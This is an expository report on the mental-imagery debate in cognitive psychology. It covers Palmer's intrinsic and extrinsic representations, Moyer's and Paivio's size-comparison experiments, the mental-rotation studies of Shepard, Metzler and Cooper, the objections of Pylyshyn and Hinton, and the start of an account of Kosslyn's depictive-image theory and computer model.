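# What behavioural performance can reveal about internal representations: the mental-imagery debate and its lessons for trained networks

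## What it means to represent, and what response times measure

The mental-imagery debate is a dispute in psychology and the philosophy of mind about how people store and use knowledge about the appearance, size and layout of things. It began in the 1970s, when experimenters found that the time people take to answer questions about shapes varies systematically with the shapes. For instance, people take longer to judge that two shapes match when the angle between them is greater. The psychologist Roger Shepard held that such times reveal a correspondence between relations in the mind and relations among objects. Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images have a spatial format, while Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the times reflect what people know about the scene they imagine. John Anderson argued that behaviour cannot decide between formats at all. Similar questions now arise about artificial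 neural networks, whose internal states researchers can read and alter.

*Perceptual comparisons through the mind's eye* (Paivio, 1975) describes an experiment that the psychologist Moyer had published two years earlier. People saw the names of two animals, such as frog and wolf, and threw a switch under the name of the larger one. The closer the two animals were in size, the longer people took. They saw only the names, and "frog" is as long a word as "wolf", so the sizes must have come from memory. Perhaps the mind represents each animal's size as something like a quantity, and people find two nearly equal quantities hard to tell apart. Or memory may hold facts about animals in some quite different form, and the delay comes from the way people look them up.

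### Content, format and process

The content of a representation is what it is about, for example that a wolf is larger than a frog. Its format is how it encodes that content. A map and a written sentence can both convey that one town lies north of another, but in different formats.

Take three sticks, A, B and C, which measure 10, 20 and 40 cm. Someone wants a record that will still answer the question "which is longer?" when the sticks are gone. One way is to draw three lines to scale. Another is to write the lengths as six-bit binary numerals: 001010, 010100 and 101000. A third is to make a table of statements: A is shorter than B, B is shorter than C, A is shorter than C. All of these records give the right answer for every pair. (Their contents do not match in every respect, since the table has lost the fact that C is twice as long as B, but for this one question the loss makes no difference.)

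Getting an answer from any of these records requires an operation, such as laying the lines side by side, reading the numerals from the left and treating 1 as outranking 0, or searching the table. A hypothesis about format and a hypothesis about the operations that use it therefore predict behaviour only in combination, as a representation-process pair.

Stephen Palmer ran into this difficulty in *The Nature of Perceptual Representation* when he tried to separate explicit from implicit information. Success on a task that requires some piece of information does not readily show whether the person held it explicitly in memory or worked it out on demand. Replacing "A is shorter than C" in the table with a procedure that chains the two remaining statements leaves the answers unchanged. Palmer considers a picture an extreme case because virtually everything in it is implicit except the locations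 of its points. A drawing of the sticks contains no mark that means "longer", so whoever uses it has to work out which stick is longer.

### Palmer's two worlds

Palmer's *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1978) provides the most useful vocabulary for sorting such cases. It distinguishes a represented world (the sticks) from a representing world (the lines, the numerals or the statements), each consisting of objects and the relations among them. Dirlich, Freksa and Furbach, in *A Central Problem in Representing Human Knowledge in Artificial Systems*, list what anyone who proposes a representation has to specify: the two worlds, the aspects of the represented world that the model covers, the aspects of the representing world that do the modelling, and the correspondences between them. The mapping must preserve at least some of the relations, but not necessarily all of them.

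The choice of which aspects to represent is easy to overlook. The drawing may leave out the sticks' weight and colour, and the thickness of its lines represents nothing. Human memory is also selective. In an informal test that Palmer reports, people who had worked in a building for at least two years could not pick out an accurate drawing of it from three others that differed substantially in the ratio of height to width and in the number of windows per floor. They preferred the least accurate drawing. They could still find the building every morning, since they only needed to know its position among its neighbours.

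Palmer's main contrast is between intrinsic and extrinsic representations, which differ in where the constraints on a relation come from. "Shorter than" is a constrained relation because nothing is shorter than itself, and because it is transitive, meaning that if A is shorter than B and B is shorter than C, then A must be shorter than C. A representation is intrinsic when the representing relation has the same inherent constraints as the relation it represents. It is extrinsic when the representing relation has an arbitrary structure and the represented one does not, so the constraints have to come from outside.

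The lines are intrinsic because nobody can draw three lines such that the first is shorter than the second, the second shorter than the third and the third shorter than the first. The table is extrinsic because "C is shorter than A" can be written in it as easily as any other sentence, so its statements can form a circle unless someone adds a rule against circles and applies it to every new entry. The numerals are also extrinsic, which is less obvious because numbers have an order of their own. But the record contains only digits, and as marks on paper 101000 is no greater than 010100. Maley makes this point about digital thermometers in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*. When the reading changes from 14 to 15, the display shows a different pattern, not a larger one. The numerals yield a transitive order because the reader compares them by place value, and a reader with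 another rule could get a different order from the same strings, or none.

Comparing lines takes a procedure too, and a careless observer can judge three nearly equal lines in a circle, calling the first longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. The judgements are then circular, even though the lines still have a consistent order of length. The difference hardly matters to a carpenter, but a psychologist has only the judgements from which to infer what is being compared.

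This report uses two terms for this contrast that are not a standard pair in the literature. Here, a representation is relation-preserving if some relation among internal states, however it comes about, corresponds to a relation among the things represented. It is structure-preserving if the medium itself has the structure of what it represents, so that no added rule is needed to enforce that structure. Palmer's intrinsic representations are structure-preserving, while his extrinsic ones can be relation-preserving at most. All three records of the sticks are relation-preserving, but only the lines are structure-preserving. Other writers use the terms differently. Maley, for example, keeps the common phrase "structure preserving" for the broad notion, while granting that "relation-preserving" would be more precise.

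Maley also gives the best illustration of how little the broad notion requires. In the example, 0 °C maps to a column of liquid 12 cm high, 1 °C to 44 cm and 2 °C to 5 cm, and we stipulate that 12 cm "comes before" 44 cm and 44 cm "comes before" 5 cm. The mapping is a homomorphism, meaning that it carries a relation on one set over to a relation on another, so it technically preserves the order of the temperatures. Maley denies that it is a structural representation, because the order among the heights is stipulated. An ordinary thermometer relies on the heights' natural order, from smaller to greater. Both instruments could use the same glass tube, so the medium alone does not determine whether a representation is structural. That depends on which relation among the heights represents the order of the temperatures.

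A representation can preserve structure even if it is coarse and changes in steps. Maley's example is a thermometer whose height moves in 1 cm steps from 0 to 100 cm, so it has only 101 heights for indefinitely many temperatures. It still qualifies because Maley requires only that the height never fall when the temperature rises. Evidence that people remember sizes only roughly, or in a few grades, would therefore not count against a structure-preserving representation of size.

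According to Dirlich and colleagues, Palmer argued that analog representations are intrinsic and propositional ones extrinsic. A propositional format consists of abstract statements with predicates and arguments, which can be true or false, like the entries in the stick table. Dirlich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a puzzle from an intelligence test, a pattern of nine fields with one missing and a black square somewhere in each of the others. The answer soon seems obvious to someone looking at the picture. A propositional version leads to the same conclusion from the same relevant content, but it has to give the row and column of every field and of the square inside it, then state that the two pairs of coordinates are equal.

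### Information, usable format and use

Researchers still disagree about what qualifies an internal state as a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This usage is common in machine learning, where any hidden layer of a network represents the network's input. A stricter usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals, be in a format the system could use, or both. The strictest requires that the system use the state, so that the state causally affects what happens next.

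The permissive usage fits imagery badly. A person can imagine a frog without one in front of them, and Baker and colleagues note that it is unclear what sensory data an imagined scene would be a function of. Treating representation as merely carrying information also leaves no room for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field reaches left for an object on the right, although their internal states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

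Under the stricter usage, format matters again. The retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a simple readout, such as a weighted sum of the signals, cannot extract it until later stages of the visual system have reformatted it. Whether a format is usable also depends on whatever reads it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. This is another example of a representation-process pair. They add that an experiment that looks for a representation tests a guess about its content and a guess about its format together, so if the experiment fails, the information may still be there in another format.

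Philosophers call a format "iconic" when relations in the world reappear as relations in the internal state, and machine-learning researchers call this "equivariance". Baker and colleagues' phrasing covers both relation-preserving and structure-preserving representations. Similarly, most of the definitions of structural representation that Maley collects require a pattern of relations in the representation that mirrors a pattern in the thing represented, but they do not specify what keeps the pattern in place.

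Moyer's result passes the strictest of these tests for content. The sizes of the animals affect people's response times, so people must have information about those sizes and use it. The result doesn't show what format that information is in.

### From times to formats

A response time is the interval between the appearance of the two names and the movement of a switch or key. It includes the time taken to read the words, find the sizes in memory, compare them and move a finger. Experimenters don't observe these steps separately, so they vary one factor, keep the rest as constant as possible, and see how the total changes. If the names are equally easy to read and the movement is the same, a change that depends on the animals' sizes must arise in retrieval or comparison. Any conclusion about the format of the stored sizes is a further guess about what kind of representation would make similar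 sizes slow to compare.

Holyoak (1977) states the general finding that people decide from memory which of two objects is larger more quickly when the objects differ more in real size. They are quick with a horse and a roach, for example, and slower with animals closer in size. Moyer found that response times fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the estimated size difference. People who compare visible patterns of different sizes produce a similar curve. He concluded that people turn the names into analog representations that preserve size and then make an "internal psychophysical judgment" between them.

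Two simpler explanations of Moyer's result had to be ruled out first. His task used every pairing of seven ranked animals, so the largest was the right answer each time it appeared, and people could have learned to favour it. But he got a similar curve when he used only the first comparison of each size difference. People might also have relied on verbal habit, since they often call elephants big and fleas small. Paivio designed his first experiment to reduce the influence of both. He had 49 students rate the size of about 175 animals and objects from 1 to 9, then built pairs with six different ratios between their ratings, from 1.17 (camel and cow) to 7 (snail and elephant). Twenty people each judged 54 pairs, with no name repeated. Response times generally fell as the ratio grew, whether the pair was two animals, two objects or one of each, apart from a bump at the ratio of 3.5 that Paivio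 attributed to odd items. Errors fell from 24 per cent at the smallest ratio to none at the largest.

Paivio thought these results were hard to explain if memory consists of abstract statements. The numerals show why that conclusion needs care. Suppose a person stores sizes as six-bit numerals and compares them one digit at a time from the left, stopping at the first difference. Comparing 001010 (10) with 101000 (40) takes one step, while comparing 001010 with 010100 (20) takes two. The person compares the pair further apart in size faster, even though all the stored numerals are the same length.

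The resemblance holds across all pairs of numbers from 0 to 63. The comparison takes an average of 5.1 steps when the numbers differ by 1, 4.2 when they differ by 2, 3.3 for a difference of 4, 2.4 for 8, 1.7 for 16 and 1 for 32. Each doubling of the difference saves a little less than one step, so the number of steps falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the difference. Paivio also found that, at equal ratios, people were generally quickest with the largest objects. The numerals reproduce this too. For example, comparing 20 with 40 takes one step, while comparing 10 with 20 takes two. This is a toy model, and nobody has proposed that people remember the sizes of objects in binary, but it reproduces the main features of the data using a format with no inherent order of size.

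Conversely, a format with the right structure can fail to produce the effect if the process is different. Here are the three sticks again, with two processes for each record.

| Record | Process | 10 against 20 | 20 against 40 | 10 against 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Take blurred looks at both until the difference is clear | most looks | fewer | fewest |
| Lines | Trace both from a common end until one stops | 10 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm |
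| Numerals | Compare from the leading digit, stop at a difference | 2 steps | 1 step | 1 step |
| Numerals | Subtract, working through all six digits | 6 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Table of all three statements | Look up the pair directly | 1 step | 1 step | 1 step |
| Table of neighbouring pairs only | Chain statements together | 1 step | 1 step | 2 steps |

Comparing the lines produces the distance effect when the looks are blurred. When someone traces the lines from a common end, the time depends only on the length of the shorter line, and the effect disappears. With numerals, too, the effect depends on the process used to compare them. With the chained table, distant pairs take longer, which is the opposite of what Moyer found, so his data are evidence against that combination of format and process.

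These results do not count against statements in general. Paivio sketched a version that would work. Each animal's name has a list of features, including "larger than the norm" or "smaller than the norm", and the more salient size is for the animal, the higher that feature is in its list. People work down both lists and respond to the first size marker they reach, which comes early for elephants and fleas. He found this account strained, and it does look ad hoc. He also considered HAM, a model of memory by Anderson and Gordon Bower that stores knowledge as networks of propositions, and concluded that it could not produce the curve without an analog process somewhere in it. Both objections concern extra assumptions. The analog account also makes one, that people read the internal quantities with some noise, but this assumption has independent support from perception, where similar sizes are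 hard to tell apart.

Stored numerals could also produce more errors for animals close in size. Comparing numerals exactly introduces no errors, but if the numeral stored for each animal is off by a few units, near pairs will sometimes come out in the wrong order and distant pairs almost never will. Some of the errors Paivio counted may also have been disagreements. He scored answers against average ratings, so he would have marked someone wrong for thinking a dove is bigger than a porcupine.

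Paivio's later experiments tested more directly whether the memory was visual. He showed pairs such as a lamp and a zebra either as words or as drawings, and sometimes drew the zebra smaller than the lamp. With drawings, people took an average of 0.61 seconds to judge real size when the drawn sizes agreed with the real ones and 0.70 when they conflicted. With words in large and small print, they took 0.80 seconds in both cases. When he asked which of the two pictured things looked farther away, the pattern reversed, as expected if people reason that a big thing drawn small must be distant. When he asked which name was easier to pronounce, people were faster with words than with pictures, so the advantage of pictures in the size task was not just that they are quick to take in.

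These experiments make it hard to maintain that people compare sizes through verbal associations with the names. They are weaker evidence about format. The conflict shows that people notice the sizes of the drawings and need time to overrule them, which they would have to do whether they remembered a zebra's size as a quantity, a numeral or a sentence. The faster responses to pictures show that a drawing gives quicker access to remembered size than a word does, but the size could be stored in any of these three forms.

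Response times could still count against the binary numerals. The number 31 is 011111 and 32 is 100000, so comparing them from the left takes one step. Comparing 32 with 47, which is 101111, takes three. A person who compared sizes this way would be faster on some close pairs than on some much more distant ones, and an experiment with enough pairs could look for these jumps in response time. If the times instead fell smoothly as the numbers grew further apart, that would be evidence against this pair of format and process. Its defender might then suppose that the numerals start from a different zero in different people, so that the jumps fall in different places and vanish in the average. Experimenters would then have to analyse each person's times separately, and the defender could answer those results with another adjustment to the process. Anderson's argument that behaviour cannot decide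 between formats depends on how far such adjustments can go.

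## Shepard's view that rotation times reveal a correspondence of relations

Shepard's argument began with *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations* (1970), in which he and Susan Chipman asked people to rank pairs of fifteen US states by how similar their shapes were. People did this once from the names alone and once while looking at outlines of the states. The two rankings were much the same, so what people remember about the states must preserve roughly the same similarities as the outlines.

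An isomorphism is a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations. Shepard and Chipman looked for a match between the relations among several objects and the relations among their representations, rather than a resemblance between each object and its own representation. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. On their view, the representation of a square has to be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of something quite unlike a square, but it need not be square itself.

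Suppose someone's memory records a square as 0000, a slightly longer rectangle as 0001 and a thin strip as 1111. The number of differing digits is 1 between the square and the rectangle, 3 between the rectangle and the strip, and 4 between the square and the strip. Most people would rank the pairs in that order, from most to least alike, so the strings can match the order of similarity among the shapes without looking like them.

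Representations with a second-order isomorphism are relation-preserving, but they may or may not be structure-preserving. Someone who had memorised statements about which states look alike would order the pairs in the same way. Fifteen states make 105 pairs, which is a lot to memorise, but a few facts about each state, such as that Colorado has four straight sides, would be enough to produce much of the same order.

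The rotation experiments extended the idea from a fixed set of shapes to a process. A real object that turns from upright to upside down passes through every orientation in between, in order. Shepard wanted to know whether anything inside a person imagining the turn passes through a matching series.

### Turning solid objects

*Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) describes an experiment in which eight adults each judged 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. People pulled a right-hand lever if the two objects had the same three-dimensional shape and a left-hand lever if they did not. The shapes were the same in half of the pairs. In the other half, one object was a rotated mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. Using mirror images also prevented people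 from telling the objects apart by a feature that only one of them had.

There were two kinds of matching pairs. In "picture-plane" pairs, one drawing was a copy of the other rotated on the page. In "depth" pairs, the object itself was rotated about a vertical axis, which shortened some edges in the drawing and lengthened others. The angle between the two objects ranged from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°.

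Response times increased linearly with the angle for both kinds of pair. Each person took about 1 second at 0°, and times at 180° ranged from 4 to 6 seconds across people. Shepard and Metzler tested each person and each kind of rotation separately, and found a strong linear trend and no significant curvature in all 16 cases. People made errors on only 3.2 per cent of the trials. They seem to have compared the drawings as solid objects, because rotations in depth took no longer than rotations in the picture plane, and should have been harder for someone comparing flat patterns.

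Shepard and Metzler estimated from the slope that people turned the objects at an average of roughly 60° per second. At that rate, each additional 60° should add one second, whether the angle grows from 20° to 80° or from 100° to 160°. A pair 80° apart should take about 2.3 seconds, with 1 second for looking and responding and 1.3 for the turn. A pair 180° apart should take 4 seconds, which is how long the fastest people took. The slowest took 6 seconds, so their rate must have been nearer 36° per second.

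All eight people said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain speed. Shepard and Metzler treated these reports with caution. They also tried to measure how much of each response time people spent deciding what to do. In some blocks of trials, people knew the axis and direction of the turn in advance. Their times still rose linearly with the angle between the objects and were at most 20 per cent shorter. Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that the imagined turn may take about 80 per cent of a typical response time.

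When comparison time rises in a straight line with the angle between two objects, the times add up. The time to compare objects at orientations A and C equals the time for A and B plus the time for B and C, as one would expect if the process passes through B on its way from A to C. Lynn Cooper, a student of Shepard's, called this indirect evidence. A procedure that checks the objects' features one at a time, and needs more checks the more their orientations differ, could produce the same line without representing the object at an intermediate orientation.

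### Testing for the orientations in between

Researchers can study the process more closely by letting people do the mental rotation before timing begins. Cooper and Shepard (1973), in *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, showed eight people a single tilted character (G, J, R, 2, 5 or 7) and asked whether it was normal or backward. Without any warning, people took about 500 milliseconds when the character was upright and about 1,000 when it was upside down. In other trials they first saw an outline of the upright character for two seconds, then an arrow that showed where its top would be.

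When the arrow stayed up for 1,000 milliseconds, people answered in about 400 milliseconds at every orientation. When it stayed up for 700, they took longer for the larger tilts, and when it stayed up for only 100, their times rose with tilt about as steeply as with no warning. This is the pattern to expect if people use the warning to turn an imagined letter in advance and need longer to finish a larger turn. Cooper and Shepard also showed the outline already tilted to the right position, so that people had nothing to turn. People then answered only about 20 milliseconds faster, so an imagined letter that they had turned themselves served nearly as well as a tilted one they had just seen.

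Koriat and Norman (1988) note that, in this work, people who knew the orientation in advance still had to perform the rotation unless they also knew which character was coming. This suggests that they rotated an image of a particular letter rather than tilting their whole frame of reference, as people do when they lean over to read a sideways sign. However, Koriat and Norman also note that Hinton and Parsons obtained a contrasting result in 1981.

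The letter times rose slowly for small tilts and then more steeply. Cooper and Shepard attributed this to letters having a normal upright position, unlike the cube figures. Hock and Tromley (1978) support this explanation in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*. They found this kind of curve for letters that still look upright over a wide range of tilts, and a straight line for letters that soon stop looking upright. People may not mentally rotate a letter that already looks upright enough.

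In *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, Cooper (1976) tested people while they were imagining a shape rotating. Her six participants already knew a set of irregular polygons from earlier experiments, which had shown them at six orientations 60° apart. She used the slopes of the response times from those experiments to work out how fast each person mentally rotated each shape. In the new experiment, a person saw a shape in its learned position for two seconds, then saw a blank circle and began to imagine the shape turning clockwise. At some point a test shape appeared in the circle, and the person judged whether it was the same shape or its mirror image.

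Cooper chose the time and orientation of each test shape together. The group's earlier response times had risen by 1.74 milliseconds per degree, so at that average rate an imagined shape would reach 120° after about 209 milliseconds. On 144 of the 252 trials, the test shape appeared at the orientation the imagined shape should just have reached. Average response times on these trials varied by only 32 milliseconds across twelve orientations. On the remaining trials, the test shape appeared 60°, 120° or 180° away from the expected orientation, and response times rose by about 1.6 milliseconds per degree of difference, a delay of nearly 0.3 seconds at 180°.

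The most informative trials were the 36 on which the test shape appeared halfway between two of the six familiar orientations. Participants had never seen the shapes in those positions, and Cooper had not told them to expect these positions. They were as fast on these trials as on the familiar ones. If they had only recalled the shape in its six known positions, one after another, they should have been slower on the new ones.

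These results are stronger evidence than a straight line because they concern the states in between. The line shows how long the whole comparison takes, whereas Cooper predicted which orientation a person would be readiest for at a given moment during the turn. Her results also count against the possibility that her practised participants had found features that identify a shape at any angle, since they would then have been fast on the unexpected trials too. Cooper had to assume that people began turning the shape at once and kept to their earlier speed, but an error in either assumption would probably have hidden the effect. If someone's rate had been off by 20 per cent, the test shape would have been 12° out after a turn of 60° and 60° out after a turn of 300°, and response times would have varied with the size of the turn.

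Turns of slightly more than 180° provide further evidence. *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition* (Tarr and Pinker, 1989) describes experiments in which people practised turning shapes in one direction and then saw shapes that needed a turn of slightly more than 180° in that direction. Their response times fell into two clusters. One matched the time for continuing the long way round, and the other matched the time for turning back the short way. A procedure that depended only on the angle between the two shapes would not be expected to produce two clusters.

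### What passes through the intermediate states

Shepard and his colleagues concluded that a person who imagines a rotation goes through a series of internal states that correspond one to one to the orientations of a turning object. This is a second-order isomorphism spread out in time. For Cooper, it requires only that at each point in the turn the person is especially prepared for a particular object in a particular orientation. The internal state need not share the structure of the object. She could not tell whether the process is continuous or moves in steps, but any steps cannot be larger than 30°.

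Some readers took the results to show much more. Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, quotes the psychologist Fred Attneave, who wrote in 1974 that he could not imagine how anyone would explain them without an analog medium. But Hinton (1979), in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, points out that Shepard himself recognised that matching intermediate states do not show that the representation is laid out in space like the object. Response times are little help in determining whether it is.

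A program could describe an object as a list of parts and their connections, with a numeral for the tilt of the whole. To compare two objects, it would raise the numeral a few degrees at a time until the tilts agreed. It would pass through the intermediate orientations in order, and if a test shape appeared halfway, it would respond fastest to one at the orientation it had reached. But the numeral could also jump straight from 40° to 100°. The program goes through 70° only because its process takes small steps, so with respect to rotation it is only relation-preserving. The pointer of a dial has to pass 70° to get from 40° to 100°, which makes it structure-preserving. Cooper's test would give the same result for both.

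Hinton had a reason to prefer descriptions. He asked more than twenty people, many of them vision researchers, to imagine a wire cube on a table, tip it until one corner stood directly above the opposite corner, and point to where the other corners would be. Only one got it right. Most placed four corners in a level square, but there are six, and they form a zigzag ring around the vertical axis. Anyone looking at a real wire cube can see this at once, and someone who could turn and inspect an image of the cube in the same way should see it too.

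Hinton argued that people store a cube as a structured description, organised around a top, a bottom and upright edges, which is of little use once a diagonal becomes the vertical. In his view, imagined transformations can still be analog, because they gradually change the values of continuous variables within a description. The cube task requires much more than a judgement of same or different, so people might manage a true image rotation with simpler shapes. Even so, it is hard to see why a true image of the cube would lose two corners.

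Shepard's later account is also quite abstract. In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (2001) treats the possible positions of an object as points in a six-dimensional space, with three dimensions for its location and three for its orientation. A motion is then a path between two points. Such a theory describes the order of the states but not what they consist of in the brain.

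### Whole images or pieces

Shepard originally hypothesised that people turn an entire image. They might instead match the objects piece by piece, for instance by turning one arm of a cube figure into line with its counterpart, checking it, and then doing the same with the next arm. Shepard and Metzler's participants gave some support to this piecemeal account. Most said that on mirror-image pairs they tried to line up one end of an object with the corresponding end of the other, and then discovered that the free ends did not match.

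Another explanation of the rotation times involves no inner rotation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* reports that Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of Shepard and Metzler's task. They argued that times rose with the angle because people had to look back and forth between the two pictures more often. This cannot explain all the results, since the letter experiments and Cooper's test have no second picture. But it makes the original cube data, which gave the cleanest straight lines, harder to interpret.

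Researchers have mostly tried to tell whether people rotate figures whole or piece by piece by making the figures more complex. If people turn one part at a time, each extra part should increase the time per degree, making the slope of response time against angle steeper. If they turn the whole image, the slope should stay the same. *Different Representations and Strategies in Mental Rotation* (Zhao and Della Sala, 2018) reviews the results, which conflict. Cooper and Podgorny found no effect of complexity with polygons in 1976, but later experiments with polygons and with cube figures did find one. A 1988 paper co-written by Shepard also found an effect. Some participants in that experiment said they had switched to turning whole figures once they knew them well, and their response times dropped sharply.

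In their own experiment, Zhao and Della Sala had 34 students fill in a questionnaire, then compared the nine with the most vivid imagery and the nine with the least vivid. Both groups turned ten-cube and eight-cube figures at about the same rate. The groups differed when the experimenters removed cubes from the middle of a figure, leaving two or three fragments. Those with vivid imagery were faster with these fragmented figures than with whole ones, and the others were slower. The groups were small, and a difference of two cubes changes a figure's complexity only slightly. People may also drop details and turn a simplified figure, in which case finding no effect of complexity would be weak evidence about how they handle the full one.

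Pylyshyn found a better way to test whether people rotate the whole image before comparing it with the test figure. He varied the difficulty of the comparison. If the rotation is over before the comparison begins, a harder comparison should add the same amount of time at every angle. On a graph of response time against angle, the line for the harder comparison should be higher than the other line but parallel to it.

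In his second experiment, people saw a figure made of six line segments next to a tilted set of three segments, and had to decide whether the three were part of the figure. Some sets were "good" parts by a measure Palmer had developed, meaning roughly that the segments belonged together and stood apart from the rest. Others were poor parts. People seemed to turn the figure at 121° per second when looking for a good part, but at only 54° per second when looking for a poor one. At these rates, turning it through 105°, the largest angle he used, would take about 0.9 seconds for a good part and 1.9 seconds for a poor one.

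The rotation rate also depended on the figure and on practice. In Pylyshyn's first experiment, when the test figure was an outline of the original, the estimated rates were 42° and 57° per second for two triangular figures and 106° per second for one of the quadrilaterals. He had expected the triangular figures to be easier. He later suggested that one of them was so nearly symmetrical that people had trouble telling it from its mirror image, and that the rate therefore depends on the difficulty of the whole task. In reply to Cooper and Podgorny, he argued that their wrong answers, chosen to look equally similar to each polygon, had made the comparisons equally hard and so removed the differences in difficulty that change the rate.

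Pylyshyn's result rules out the simplest model, in which people turn the whole image once and compare it once. But someone who fails to find a poor part might turn the whole image again and look again. If poor parts needed on average 2.2 times as many turns as good ones, the slopes would differ as much as they did. Five of the thirteen people in the first experiment described something like this, a mixture of attending to fragments, turning again and rescanning. The second experiment had only four participants, all from the first.

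Pylyshyn argued only against rotation of the entire image. He allowed that people might rotate its parts in an analog way, although he found this unpromising. In that case, Shepard's conclusion about intermediate states could still hold for each part, which would pass through the orientations between its start and its end. But it would no longer follow that the whole figure is at 60° at any one moment. The best evidence that the whole figure passes through such intermediate orientations is Cooper's experiment, in which people judged complete shapes, but they had practised with those shapes for hours.

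### Flat slopes

Response times sometimes do not depend on the angle at all, which is a problem for the view that people have to turn an image to compare shapes. Tarr and Pinker review many such findings. For example, people name tilted letters in nearly the same time at every orientation, and take longer with larger tilts mainly when they have to say whether a letter is normal or backward. One proposal is that people recognise shapes from a description that does not depend on orientation, and rotate only to tell left from right. But Cohen and Kubovy (1993), in *Mental rotation, mental representation, and flat slopes*, report response times that do not rise with the angle even for judgements about mirror images, so rotation is not always necessary there either.

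Practice explains part of this. In Tarr and Pinker's experiments, people learned to name new shapes. At first, they took longer the further a shape was rotated from the orientation they had studied, with slopes like those in the classic experiments. After much practice, they were almost equally fast at all the practised orientations. When Tarr and Pinker then showed the same shapes at new orientations, the times rose again with the distance from the practised ones. People had apparently stored several views of each shape and rotated a new view to match one of them. If they had learned a description that works at any angle, they should have named the shapes just as quickly at the new orientations.

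Flat response times can even be evidence for rotation. When Tarr and Pinker showed people mirror images of the trained shapes and asked only for their names, response times were the same at every orientation. A two-dimensional shape can always be aligned with its mirror image by flipping it over, like a page. The axis of the flip depends on the shape's tilt, but the angle is always 180°, so anyone who aligns the shapes this way turns them the same distance every time. Cooper and Shepard's response times were flat after a full second of warning for a different reason: people had finished turning before the letter appeared.

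Practice can thus change the process, and therefore the slope, even when the shapes stay the same. Flat slopes show that a linear rise in response time in one task does not prove that people must always rotate. They do not undermine Cooper's result, because her participants responded slowly to unexpected orientations and quickly to expected ones in the same session with the same shapes.

### Whether the task uses imagery at all

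Shepard and Metzler never told people to form an image. Their participants said afterwards that they had done so, but some psychologists gave such reports little weight, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that at least one researcher still questioned in 1999 whether the task involves imagery. Cooper did tell people to imagine a rotation, which ties her results more closely to imagery as people experience it. But the instruction may also have led her participants to try to produce the results they thought she wanted, which psychologists call experimental demand.

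The two kinds of experiment partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Demand can hardly explain the times of people who were not told to imagine anything, and the instructed experiments show that deliberate imagining produces the same kind of times. Cooper's results would also have been hard to fake. A participant would have had to track where the shape should be to within a fraction of a second, then delay each answer in proportion to the error. Such tracking is close to what Shepard says people do, although it would not require an image.

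There is better evidence that the imagery need not be visual. People blind from birth also take longer with larger angles, and researchers generally suppose that they imagine the feel of an object or its movement. Motor processes may contribute to imagined rotation in sighted people too. According to *Motor Processes in Mental Rotation*, Shepard's group had emphasised visual mechanisms. But the states between orientations could just as well belong to a system that plans how a hand would turn the object.

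## Kosslyn's view that images have a spatial format

Shepard's conclusion is about the order of the states a person passes through while imagining a turn. Stephen Kosslyn made a further claim about what those states are like. In his view, a visual image is a pattern in an inner medium that behaves like a small screen: it has edges, it can show only limited detail, and some places on it are closer together than others. In *On the demystification of mental imagery*, Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) set out this theory, the experiments behind it and a computer program that simulates it. They started from a metaphor, the cathode ray tube on which computers of the time drew pictures from stored data.

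Kosslyn calls such images depictive. A representation depicts an object if each part of it represents the corresponding part of the object. The rear of an imagined car, for example, represents the rear of the car. The phrase "my car" does not depict the car, because "my" stands for no part of the car. In *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* (1978), Kosslyn contrasts a drawing of a ball on a box with the statement ON(BOX, BALL). The statement has a separate symbol for the relation, which in the drawing emerges from the positions of the ball and the box.

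A depictive image also cannot show a shape without giving it some size and orientation. A statement can describe something as square without specifying its tilt, but dots that form a square must have some tilt. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, doubts that either this requirement or the correspondence between parts reveals a special format. He argues that any representation built from components has such a correspondence. Some features of an image may also be obligatory because of the task. For example, nobody can imagine a printed B that is neither a capital nor a small letter, but this follows from what it means to imagine seeing a printed B.

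Kosslyn's third requirement is that an image preserve the spatial relations among the parts, including their relative distances. To call an image depictive is therefore to claim that it preserves structure. Suppose someone remembers a map as a list of distances: hut to tree 2 cm, tree to rock 3 cm, hut to rock 9 cm. No flat map could have these distances, since the route from hut to rock through the tree is only 5 cm. A list can still contain them unless a rule excludes such entries, but nobody can place three dots on paper at those distances. A list of the true distances would have the second-order isomorphism that Shepard looked for, but it would not be depictive.

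### The computer model

Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz wrote the first version of the program, and the 1979 article describes a later one. Its long-term memory holds two kinds of file. One records how an object looks as a list of points, each defined by an angle and a distance from a centre. The other holds facts in a propositional format, such as that a chair has a cushion and that the cushion lies flush on the seat. These propositional files also contain instructions for finding a part by testing for patterns, such as a horizontal line that meets vertical ones.

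Kosslyn therefore never claimed that all visual memory is pictorial. One of his experiments shows why his model needs facts as well as images. People looked at an array of letters, and after it disappeared the experimenters described it as either "six columns of three" or "three rows of six". People who heard the first description later took longer to form an image of the array, although everyone had seen the same letters.

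In the program, an image is a pattern of filled and empty cells in a grid. Kosslyn and colleagues call the corresponding structure in people the visual buffer and suggest that vision uses it too. The grid's cells are most active at the centre and less active towards the edge. Small shapes lose detail because they cover too few cells, and every pattern fades unless the program refreshes it.

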